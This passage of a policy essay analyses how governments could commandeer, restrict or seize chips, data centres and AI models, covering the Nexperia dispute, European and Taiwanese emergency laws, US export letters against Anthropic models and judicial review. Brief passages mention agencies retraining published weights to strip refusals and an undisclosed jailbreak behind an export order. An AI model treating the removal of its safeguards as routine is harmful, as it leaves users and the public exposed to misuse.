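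On October 4, China began requiring a licence for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Karremans told parliament that under his order, exports from every Nexperia factory worldwide could and must continue. The Chinese government's rule prevailed at the Chinese plants, and some customers ran out of chips and had to stop production. Honda temporarily halted factories in China and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers*.

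The shortage began to ease after China and the United States announced an agreement on November 1 that included Nexperia's exports. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, saying that China seemed to be granting licences, Nexperia showed no sign of returning to its earlier conduct, and the court's measures remained in place. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites. CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) reports that car companies found ways around the shortage.

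### A head office without its factories

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and the United Kingdom. It ships them to plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines, which cut them into chips, then package and test the chips. About 70 percent of its chips went through China before the dispute. A Dutch order could keep equipment in Hamburg or stop the head office from selling a patent, but it couldn't force a factory in Dongguan to ship packaged chips.

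The 1952 text allowed a minister to require action outside the Netherlands. Such an order binds the Dutch company, which normally controls its foreign subsidiaries by appointing their directors. But a Chinese subsidiary's managers are subject to Chinese law, and whoever holds its official seals and is registered as its legal representative can usually act in its name. If the people running the subsidiary ignore the head office, the Dutch owner has to ask Chinese officials or courts for help. In October 2025, Nexperia's Chinese unit told its staff they could refuse outside instructions.

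The European side also had some leverage because the Chinese plants needed its wafers, which it stopped sending in October, citing unpaid bills. The Chinese unit looked for other suppliers, and Tom's Hardware reports that in 2026 the unit claimed to have made small batches of chips on 12-inch wafers, a size the Dutch company doesn't produce. The most likely supplier is a Shanghai factory that Zhang runs. The Chinese unit also says it delivered more than 11 billion chips after mid-October 2025. These are the unit's own claims, but they are consistent with *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026), which describes a business splitting into separate Chinese and European supply chains.

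Nexperia's head office said in October 2026 that it had received no substantive answer to its requests for financial data on its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak* (2026) reported that revenue at the rest of the company grew again in the third quarter of 2026.

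Karremans wrote that without his order, Nexperia's European wafer production would soon have disappeared. Nobody can test that, and the court's investigation has not finished. The European factories remain, so the veto may well have prevented that loss. But he also wanted to preserve the mutual dependence between Europe and Asia, which he thought made supplies more secure. The dispute has weakened that dependence by giving the Chinese plants a strong reason to find other wafers.

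### The fight over ownership in 2026

On February 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang's suspension and the other measures in place. IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026) says the investigation could last until August 2029. In May, Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its directors in a Dongguan court for about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). In August, the court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries.

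Nexperia's court-appointed managers have proposed splitting the company, with Wingtech keeping the Chinese operations and outside investors taking a majority of the rest. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others, accusing them of building a competing supply chain in China. On November 2 the Dongguan court barred several Nexperia managers and companies from transferring shares, assets or intellectual property. The managers are still sounding out investors about buying a majority or minority stake, Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen* reports.

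On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, to withdraw claims it had filed in China, and not to enforce the Dongguan ban. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* puts the maximum penalty at €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* in Global Times, a state media outlet.

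The Chinese court's fines are much smaller, at 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) a day, or roughly $5.5 million a year. But the court has already frozen assets worth more than $300 million, and it doesn't need anyone in the Netherlands to cooperate. Neither side has regained control of the whole company. The Dutch measures have also hurt Wingtech, whose revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026. It lost 623 million yuan in that period, after making a profit of 1.5 billion yuan a year earlier.

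### Dutch lithography licences

The Netherlands has a much stronger hold over ASML. The company needs a Dutch licence to sell its most advanced chip-printing machines outside the EU, and since September 2023 it has also needed one for some older types. By refusing a licence, the government can stop a machine built in Veldhoven from reaching a buyer anywhere outside the EU, but the Netherlands has no factory that could use the machines to make AI chips.

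A larger state may still try to decide how a small one uses such a power. A US bill, the Match Act, would have the United States and its allies agree on joint export rules, and would let Washington impose its own if they couldn't. Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its laws. The Dutch company ASML gets about 20 percent of its revenue from China. Supporters have attached the bill to the US defence budget, which Sjoerdsma thought was unlikely to fail. A vote is expected in mid-December.

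### France, the United Kingdom and Taiwan compared

The Dutch law lets a minister act quickly against a single company. Other governments have broader powers, but those powers are usually harder to trigger.

| Law | Trigger | Reach | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: defence code, as reformed in 2023 | A current or foreseeable threat to the population, territory, institutions or essential activities, or a need to meet defence commitments abroad | People, companies, property and services | Direct material losses, but not lost profits |
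| United Kingdom: Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security | Almost anything that emergency regulations can cover, including property | Regulations may provide it or not, subject to human rights law |
| United Kingdom: National Security and Investment Act 2021 | A deal that gives someone control or influence over a company or asset and may threaten national security | The companies, people and assets involved in the deal | No general right to it, though ministers can offer financial help |
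| Taiwan: All-out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act | War, imminent war or a grave emergency, followed by a presidential emergency decree | Largely whatever the decree covers | Likely to depend on the decree |

### France

France's military planning law of August 2023 replaced much of a patchwork of requisition rules, some of them from the nineteenth century. The cabinet can now authorize requisitions by decree, and a faster procedure exists for urgent defence needs. The threat only has to be foreseeable, so the government could act before an attack. Requisitions must be proportionate, and officials are supposed to use them only if they can't get what they need in time by other means.

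The law covers people and services as well as property, so it suits AI companies better than a power limited to buildings and equipment. If a cyberattack disabled hospital computers, the government could requisition a French data centre, the cloud service that runs there and the engineers who know how to operate it. It could also try to requisition a model from Mistral, the leading French developer, although nobody appears to have tested whether the law covers a copy of unpublished weights.

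Compensation could fall short of the owner's losses. Suppose a data centre spent €20 million on electricity and staff during a three-month requisition, and would have made €15 million in profit from its usual customers. The owner could claim the €20 million, wear on the machines and a normal return on its capital, but not the lost profit as such.

The same 2023 law also lets the government take the lighter step of requiring defence suppliers to hold stocks and to fill military orders ahead of others, much as a US rated order does. France has data centres, plenty of nuclear electricity and one prominent AI developer within its territory, but like the rest of the EU, it has no factory for leading AI processors.

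### The United Kingdom

The Civil Contingencies Act looks like the most powerful of these laws. Emergency regulations under it can override other laws and allow the government to requisition, confiscate or destroy property. An emergency can include serious disruption to communications, energy, money or health services, so a large cloud failure might qualify. Ministers could then take over a data centre to keep hospital systems running.

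The act also has strict safeguards. The regulations must be urgent, proportionate and needed because existing laws might not be enough. They lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. They can't require military service or ban strikes, and the maximum prison sentence for breaking them is three months. The government has never used these powers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it chose to pass a new law instead. The act allows confiscation without compensation, but an owner could argue that this violates the human right to property.

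Ministers have used the National Security and Investment Act much more, including against Nexperia. In 2021 Nexperia took full ownership of a chip factory in Newport, Wales. In November 2022 the British government ordered it to sell at least 86 percent of the factory, and Nexperia later agreed to sell it to the American company Vishay for $177 million. The order worked because the factory was in Wales, where the British government could enforce it, whereas the Dutch government lacked that power in Dongguan.

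The act also covers valuable information such as source code and algorithms, so ministers could probably stop a British developer from selling or licensing its model weights to a foreign company. In 2022 they blocked the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They can also appoint someone to run or supervise a business under an order. But ministers can't use these powers on a developer that isn't selling or licensing anything or taking on a new investor. The act also can't reach Google's purchase of the London AI developer DeepMind, which took place in 2014, long before the earliest deals it covers.

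The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers a more direct way to instruct data centres. The government introduced it in November 2025, and the House of Commons approved it in principle in January 2026. As introduced, the bill would regulate data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for its own use. Ministers could direct regulated companies to take or avoid specific actions in response to a cyber threat, if the direction was necessary for national security and proportionate. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to £17 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

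The bill as introduced contains no specific power to shut down an AI model. If hackers were using a model in a British data centre to attack the electricity grid, ministers might be able to direct the operator to disconnect it. They would have a weaker case for shutting down a model that gave dangerous biological advice, because such advice doesn't threaten a computer network. An explicit shutdown power would remove this doubt, but it would reach only machines in Britain, so the same model could keep running in Virginia.

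Britain has data centres, publicly funded supercomputers, many of DeepMind's researchers, and Arm, whose chip designs are widely used in data centres. But it has no factory that makes leading AI processors, and American companies own much of its cloud capacity. Ministers could shut down a server in Britain more easily than they could obtain the weights of Google's latest model.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's mobilization law mostly covers peacetime preparation, such as surveying factories and materials and holding exercises. To mobilize, the president must issue an emergency decree with the cabinet's agreement and submit it to the legislature within 10 days. If the legislature rejects the decree, it immediately loses its force.

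Taiwan's last emergency decree followed an earthquake in September 1999. It let officials requisition empty houses, rescue equipment, vehicles and aircraft. A wartime decree could cover TSMC's factories, and might require the company to make chips for missiles before chips for foreign data centres. Taiwan's government would control the world's main source of advanced chips, but it would still depend on foreign suppliers for parts, chemicals and fuel. A factory set up to make Nvidia's processors also can't easily switch to a different design.

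Export law is easier to use because officials don't need to declare an emergency. Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic high-tech goods, and in June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's diplomatic office there, but suspended the limits two days later. A ban on exporting AI processors would affect developers worldwide, but it would also cut TSMC's income and damage relations with the United States, on which Taiwan depends for weapons.

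Taiwan has some data centres and local language models, but the weights of the leading models are elsewhere. Even its control of chipmaking has weakened, because TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona. Taiwan's government could order the company's head office to stop production there or bring its engineers home. But the plant and its machines are in the United States, so if the US government objected, Taiwan would have much the same problem that the Dutch government had with Nexperia's plants in China.

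## Would taking control give a government a working AI system?

Suppose a government has a valid order against a leading developer and the cloud company that runs the developer's newest model, and wants to use the model for its own work. It would still have to keep the machines running, find people who understand the software, and replace the model as better ones appear.

### Chips and chip factories

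A government that takes over AI processors on its own territory can use them straight away, but they break down often. In a 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models, Meta described 54 days of training on about 16,000 Nvidia processors. Unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times, about once every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Its engineers had to intervene heavily only three times because Meta's software handled the rest automatically. Officials would need that software too if they wanted to train a model. Running a finished model would be easier, since a service can send requests to another machine when one fails.

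The US government could put its orders for replacement processors ahead of other customers' orders, but TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Other governments also depend on American software. A seized processor would keep working without Nvidia's consent, but Nvidia can withhold repairs and updates. US export rules also forbid companies from servicing chips they know reached the country illegally.

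A chip factory would be much harder to run without its suppliers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chip-printing machines if China invaded Taiwan. Even if nobody disabled them, the machines would still need regular maintenance from ASML. An invader could halt most of the world's supply of AI chips in a day but might be unable to restart it.

### Data centres

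A domestic data centre is probably the easiest layer for a government to use, provided its operators stay. It already has power, cooling and staff who know how to run it.

Serving a model can take little of this capacity. In early 2025 DeepSeek published figures showing that it used about 1,800 Nvidia processors on average over a day to run its V3 and R1 models for the public. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that a 1-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000 chips. At that ratio, an order for 100 megawatts would cover about 50,000 chips, many times the number DeepSeek used. The comparison is rough, because chips differ and newer models may need more computing for each request. But a government that only wanted a model for its own staff probably wouldn't need to take over a whole data centre.

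Keeping up with other developers takes far more computing power. xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, would hold around 470,000 chips at the same ratio of power to chips. A government that wanted to train competitive models would have to take capacity on that scale from companies already using it.

Those companies may also keep their only copy of some data in the building. Iranian strikes damaged Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in March 2026. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), AWS said in September that it couldn't restore data held only in one of its zones there. Officials who wiped servers to make room for their own work could also permanently destroy data that customers hadn't copied elsewhere.

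### Weights and the software around them

Copying the weights is quick. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion learned numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 11 minutes. The government would also need any encryption keys and a way to check that it had received the right version. It would then have to guard its copy, because foreign spies would have another place to steal the model from.

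Meta needed 16 processors in two machines to run that model at full precision, with software to divide the work between them. A developer may have written its software for a type of chip the government doesn't have. Officials would also need to copy and run the developer's classifiers, which are separate models.

The methods used to build a model are harder to transfer than its weights. jhallard points out that a competing developer knows immediately how to use extra processors, but may struggle to adopt another company's techniques because those techniques suit a particular model design. Much of the most valuable knowledge is held by experienced staff and has never been written down.

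### How quickly a frozen model falls behind

Running a model takes far fewer people than improving it. Meta's Llama 3 paper lists more than 500 contributors. Some of them helped only briefly, so a smaller team might be able to do the work, but a handful of civil servants clearly couldn't.

Without those people, the government's model would stay the same while others improved. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) also describes leading models as losing their value within months. jhallard expects a seized model to fall behind the best commercial ones within a quarter. In early 2026, jhallard estimated that American developers were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap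 stayed the same, a copy taken on its release day would lose its lead over Chinese models in about seven months.

An older model can still be useful. The US military kept using Claude in the Iran war after its talks with Anthropic collapsed. jhallard accepts that armed forces often value reliability over the newest technology. A model that translates documents well today will still do so next year. But in cyberwarfare, an opponent with a better model may find flaws that the older one misses.

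Governments have trouble hiring people for this work. Lockwood (2024) argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that higher pay alone won't solve the problem, and that plans for public AI tend to ignore how different government work is from industry. The proposal to nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic might face less resistance from staff, because it would apply only if the companies failed financially. The government would then turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Some staff might welcome that, although the best would still have other offers.

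### Does a determined state always get its way?

jhallard assumes that a government will get what it wants when the stakes are high enough. On this view, the wording of the Defense Production Act in 2026 hardly matters, because a state can change the law, use emergency powers or take property by eminent domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that the United States could give up some of its options to commandeer or expropriate companies. In *AI #132 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi doubted that such a promise would restrain the government, replying that events around Intel showed it could break norms and take things regardless of what it had agreed to.

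Companies also can't easily escape by moving abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* explains that moving controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them. A leading developer would need to move millions of chips, far more than the few thousand that smugglers often move at a time. A president could also use IEEPA to block the foreign transactions that a move would require, which fits the law much better than using it to direct work inside the United States. A developer that abandoned its American machines would struggle to replace them, because the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an estimate in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025).

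This is convincing about relocation, but the government would be stopping relocation. Redwood Research itself considers it much easier to prevent a company from leaving than to nationalize it, though a company that can't leave can still work slowly.

If a government took control of an AI developer, jhallard expects the developer's work to slow down. In an invented scenario, the government forces a developer to remove its model's refusals. The staff stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves, and the new version takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people resign over a month, and the resulting reorganization slows everyone else. The government ends up controlling a company that no longer makes the best models. Officials might not notice the slowdown at first, because they can count audits and check benchmark scores but can't easily tell how hard researchers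 are trying.

jhallard's best real evidence is Meta, which offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars and still hadn't rejoined the leading US developers by early 2026. But a former insider may overestimate how hard insiders are to replace. xAI was founded only in 2023, and jhallard already lists it as a possible member of the leading group. Money and chips can apparently rebuild a lot of expertise within a few years if skilled people want to join, which they may not if the employer has just seized their old company.

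The assets are also spread across companies. Amazon supplies computing power to Anthropic, for example, so a government that took over Anthropic would not gain control of Amazon's servers. Officials would need orders or contracts covering several companies, and a few months of litigation could take up most of the time a model stays ahead of its competitors.

A state can put pressure on individual researchers. Many of those at American developers are on visas, and jhallard suggests that the government could speed up renewals for those who work at cooperative companies, or require security clearances for some AI work and exempt the companies it prefers. But threatening visas may drive researchers abroad. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money, though it doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete with US companies. A reader commenting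 on the LessWrong copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* notes that foreign companies such as Mistral are already recruiting staff from American developers. A government could therefore take control of a company but lose the staff who made it valuable.

The strongest reply for the state is that it can wait. Developers are automating their own research, and jhallard thinks that a company dependent on 200 irreplaceable researchers might eventually depend on 15 executives. Governments know how to pressure executives, by replacing them, demanding board seats or threatening them with personal liability. Nobody knows how soon companies might reach that point. Anyone who makes this argument also concedes that coercion works poorly for now, at least if the government wants better models and not just a copy of an existing one.

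The claim that a determined state always prevails is hard to test, because its supporters can say that any government that gave up wasn't determined enough. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that any move to total state control would depend on how each government perceives the risks and on leaps in AI development. A government that was frightened enough might take over a developer even if doing so slowed the developer's work. It would probably get legal control and a copy of the current model, but there is much weaker evidence that it could force the company to build an equally competitive successor.

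### When two governments give opposite orders

When an asset is abroad, the company that owns it may receive conflicting orders from two governments, and it often obeys whichever can hurt it more. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with many of them. Several large companies left Iran anyway, because they couldn't risk losing access to American banks and customers. But a factory's host government may have more influence over its workers, as the Dutch government found with Nexperia's plants in China.

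Suppose France requisitioned a cloud service in an American-owned data centre near Paris, and the US government ordered the parent company to cut it off. French officials could guard the building, keep the power on and stop the company from using the machines. But if the company managed user accounts, software updates or encryption keys from the United States, it could still make the service unusable. Keeping all these functions in France would reduce the risk.

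### What the CLOUD Act covers

Much of the European debate about American cloud companies concerns the CLOUD Act of 2018. In 2016 a US appeals court had ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give drug investigators data it stored in Ireland. Congress responded with the Act, which added a section to Title 18 of the U.S. Code requiring communications and cloud providers to disclose the contents of communications and customer records in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they are stored. CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* explains that this can include data about European and British customers.

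The law is narrower than some critics suggest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) says the law created no new power to acquire data. Investigators who want the contents of communications still need a warrant, which a judge can grant only on probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The legal scholars Swire and Daskal add that the law applies only to criminal investigations, since separate laws govern intelligence requests, and doesn't reach a company operating entirely outside the United States. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with another country's law.

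The section doesn't mention models or weights. A developer's own weights on its own servers are neither a customer's communication nor a record about a customer, so the law probably gives investigators no claim to them. It might cover weights that a French developer stored with an American cloud company, because a customer's stored files might count as the contents of a communication. Investigators would still need probable cause to believe, for example, that the developer had stolen the weights. A warrant would let them collect the weights as evidence, but wouldn't authorize an agency to run the model as a service.

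Users' conversations are much easier to obtain. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and a model's responses are contents of communications, and that investigators therefore need a warrant to obtain them. Homeland Security investigators have obtained a warrant for an OpenAI account, and the FBI used one to get a suspect's prompts from xAI.

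An opinion article in Computer Weekly links the CLOUD Act to the June suspension of Anthropic's models and sensibly advises businesses to ask who has legal power over their provider. However, the suspension relied on export law. Reforming the CLOUD Act would protect European customers' data, but it would not stop Washington from cutting off a model.

### American chips in the Gulf

The UAE is building a 5-gigawatt AI project led by G42, a company controlled by the country's national security adviser. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other US technology. The first 200 megawatts should start operating this year, according to Reuters, though the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says 500. At the Middle East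 Institute's ratio of chips to power, 200 megawatts would supply about 100,000 chips.

The UAE could send police to take over the site, but the US government controls much of what the site needs. A US rule from July 2026 lets G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence until April 6, 2027. EnterpriseAM reports that they must then apply to the Commerce Department for licences unless they have become US companies, a step the rule doesn't define. Much of the software is also American. If the UAE seized the data centres, it would have the chips already there, but could lose access to new chips, technical support and OpenAI's models.

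What Washington could do with the machines is less certain. Soon after the two governments announced their deals, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* found it unclear what rights the United States would have over how the chips were used, or how it could punish violations. One proposal was for "data embassies", where data stored in the Gulf would be subject to US jurisdiction. According to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, the Emirati and Saudi partnerships vary considerably in how much operational control they give the United States.

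A third country can disrupt the service without any legal authority, as Iran showed in March when its strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters' sources say the UAE will now probably spread the 5-gigawatt project across the country and may build some of it underground. This would make the system harder to destroy, but anyone who took it over would have more sites to staff and secure.

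### Why published weights escape recall

A government can order a developer to take down its published weights, but copies that others have downloaded keep working. Even a release the developer didn't intend can be impossible to reverse. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a file that users could download from one another. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but the model continued to circulate.

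People also retrain, compress and rename the models they download, so a search for the original file would miss many of the resulting versions. Compressing the largest Llama 3 model to half a byte per number reduces it from 810 gigabytes to about 203, small enough for a single large server.

A government can still order popular websites to remove the weights and cloud companies to stop running the model, which would put the largest models out of reach for most ordinary users. But that wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group with its own machines. thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no bill can both deal with catastrophic risks and let people publish any open model they like.

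Governments can also use published weights instead of commandeering. An agency can download a model, retrain it to remove refusals and run it on its own computers, without depending on an unwilling company. The model may be less capable, and the agency still needs engineers. But if it mainly wants to avoid a supplier's conditions, this may work better than seizing a stronger model it can't improve.

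### What an order can achieve at each layer

The table assumes that the government has legal authority over whatever is on its territory.

| Layer | Can an order get the government use of it? | Can an order stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres at home | Usually, if operators stay and parts keep arriving | Yes, often within hours |
| Chip factories at home | Only while foreign suppliers cooperate | Yes |
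| A domestic company's data centres abroad | Unlikely without the host country's help | Often, through the parent company |
| A foreign company's factories and data centres abroad | No | No, unless they depend on something the government can withhold |
| Unpublished weights held at home | A working copy, if the government also gets the keys, software and chips | Yes, if nobody has leaked them |
| A model the developer runs for users | The current version, if the company complies; better versions depend on its staff | Yes, often the same day |
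| Published weights | No order needed | No, though it can limit large-scale hosting |

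## Who holds these powers inside the state, and who can check them?

One cabinet member, Howard Lutnick, issued the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Congress didn't vote on it, no judge saw it first, and by Kessler's account the law didn't require other agencies to review it. Many of the powers work this way. A legislature grants them, sometimes decades in advance, and a single office then decides when to use them.

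| Order | Who issues it | Who else must agree first |
|---|---|---|
| US: rated order | An agency that Commerce has authorized, such as the Defense Department | Nobody outside the executive |
| US: allocation order | The Commerce Department | The president, if it controls the general civilian market |
| US: sanctions under IEEPA | The president, usually with Treasury or Commerce carrying them out | Nobody |
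| US: "is informed" letter | The commerce secretary or the Bureau of Industry and Security | Nobody |
| US: supply chain designation for military systems | The defense secretary | Nobody outside the department |
| US: emergency electricity order | The energy secretary | Nobody |
| US: takeover of communications facilities | The president | Nobody |
| China: national mobilization | The president | The legislature's Standing Committee, unless the threat is immediate |
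| China: requisition during a mobilization | Governments from the county level up | Nobody outside the government |
| China: request for help with intelligence work | An intelligence agency | Nobody |
| EU: priority order for chips | The Commission | The Council, which must first activate the crisis stage |
| EU: restriction on an AI model | The Commission | Nobody |

Only Chinese mobilizations and European chip orders need a vote beforehand. Individual European governments can act as quickly as the US government, since a single Dutch minister issued the Nexperia order.

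### How an American emergency ends

Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends if the president ends it, if Congress passes a joint resolution to end it, or if the president does not renew it by its anniversary. Presidents usually renew emergencies. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO, counts more than 40 still in force, the oldest from 1979.

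In 1976 Congress gave itself the power to end a national emergency with a resolution that didn't need the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled out that kind of legislative veto in *Chadha*. The Niskanen Center's *There’s Bipartisan Consensus on Reforming the National Emergency System* explains that Congress must now pass a measure through both houses and present it to the president. The president can then veto it, as Trump did with the resolution to end his border wall emergency.

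The timetable is also slow by AI industry standards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a committee has 15 days to report a resolution and the full house has three more to vote, after which the other house repeats both steps. The total is 36 days before any veto, twice as long as the June controls on Anthropic lasted. Each house can also vote to set the deadlines aside. The House did so in March 2025 for resolutions against one of the tariff emergencies, by deciding that the rest of that year's session would not count as calendar days.

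The National Emergencies Act requires both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should continue. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee met twice to consider the Iran emergency in 1979–80. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting in the next quarter-century. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and one had become law. That resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden planned to end it.

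Even if they had enough votes, lawmakers might hesitate to pass a resolution, because it would end the whole emergency. If a president used the 2015 cyber emergency against an AI company's foreign business, Congress couldn't free the company by resolution without also lifting sanctions on foreign hackers. Under the U.S. Code, the company would still owe any penalties it had already incurred.

### Why export orders are hard to challenge

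The government can issue an export order without declaring an emergency, so Congress has no emergency declaration to terminate. Export orders are also harder to challenge in court than sanctions orders. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets judges set aside decisions that are unlawful, poorly reasoned or procedurally defective. But Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most of the Commerce Department's export decisions from that act's rules on public comment and judicial review.

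IEEPA has no such exemption. In a case from the years when export controls depended on IEEPA, the D.C. Circuit (2010) noted that the law doesn't mention judicial review and turned to the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can therefore get fuller judicial review of an order under emergency sanctions law than of one under the ordinary export system.

Section 4821 leaves companies little room to challenge Commerce in court, as FedEx's case shows. In 2017 Commerce accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts to restricted buyers in France and Pakistan. FedEx's screening software had flagged a buyer only if the name exactly matched the government's list. The company paid $500,000 and later sued, arguing unsuccessfully that Commerce couldn't hold it liable for helping with violations it didn't know about.

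In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, Judge Millett (2022) explained that a company can still argue that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. But the company must show that the agency plainly exceeded a limit set by Congress, and an ordinary misreading of the law isn't enough. Millett cited an earlier court's view that such claims are unlikely to succeed.

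Under ordinary review, a judge could decide whether using a model over the internet is an export, but under the FedEx standard, a judge might think Commerce had got this wrong and still rule in its favour. A claim that Lutnick skipped a step would have a better chance, provided the step was mandatory.

Companies can also still bring constitutional claims. The trial court considered FedEx's due process argument before rejecting it. An AI company could argue that an export order punished it for its speech, as Anthropic successfully argued against the Pentagon in San Francisco. But it would need evidence of the officials' motives, and most officials reveal less about their motives on social media than Trump and Hegseth did. A company that disobeyed an order and faced a civil fine would get a formal hearing, but few would risk prosecution to get one.

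The executive has also tried to widen the exemptions. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all agency actions on moving goods, services, data or technology across the border are "foreign affairs functions", which are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act (Maruyama, Anand and Reinsch, 2025). Read literally, his declaration covers much of the AI industry's foreign business. But courts don't have to accept his definition, and Donohue (2026) finds that they have been narrowing the foreign affairs exception.

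### An order that only one company sees

Commerce did not publish the June letter. Anthropic announced it the same evening, but the text became public only on June 16, through Bloomberg, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Until then, lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security discussed a power over exports linked to weapons of mass destruction, but the letter cited a rule about military intelligence.

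A customer can't easily challenge an order it hasn't read, and other developers can't tell whether the same reasoning covers their models. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Without published criteria, outsiders couldn't tell whether there was a good reason to treat those models differently. Lawmakers may not hear of an order either. Section 4821 requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, but a letter to one company doesn't amend them.

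Anthropic could hardly have hidden a worldwide shutdown, but an order to drop one foreign customer might stay secret for years, especially if the company wanted to remain on good terms with Commerce. Officials have reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, because publishing it would help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding the legal basis for the order.

### How long relief takes

| Order | When it took effect | When relief came | Who provided it |
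|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of the steel mills, 1952 | Within hours | After 55 days | The Supreme Court |
| Ban on TikTok downloads, 2020 | Never | Hours before the ban was due to start | A federal judge |
| Dutch order against Nexperia, 2025 | Immediately | After 50 days | The minister who issued it |
| Trump's and Hegseth's February 27 measures against Anthropic | Agencies began complying the same day | After 27 days, with a final ruling after 181 | A federal judge |
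| Pentagon exclusion under section 4713, March 2026 | Immediately | None so far; a court upheld it after 206 days | Nobody |
| Export letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | In less than five hours | Partly after 14 days, fully after 18 | The Commerce Department |

TikTok got relief in time because the government had announced the ban in advance. Anthropic had no such notice in February. It took ten days to sue and another 17 to win a suspension, according to the chronology in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Although that is quick for a court, 27 days is a long time for a company whose newest model may soon be overtaken.

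The appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon had not violated due process by acting first, because it promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it and gave the company an opportunity to contest the decision, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Anthropic took less time to get Fable 5 back by negotiating with Commerce than to get a court to suspend the February measures. Other companies will probably conclude that negotiating is faster than going to court. But when a company settles to get its product back, no court decides whether the order was legal.

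### Courts in Europe, the Party in China

If the European Commission restricts a model, the developer can ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the decision. The restriction stays in force during the case, although the court's president can suspend it if the matter is urgent. The court can also cancel or reduce a fine.

The court can move fairly quickly. When the EU banned the Russian broadcaster RT in March 2022, RT's French company sued within about a week. The court's president refused to suspend the ban that month, so RT's channels stayed off the air while the case was pending. In July, less than five months after RT sued, the court upheld the ban in a reasoned, public decision.

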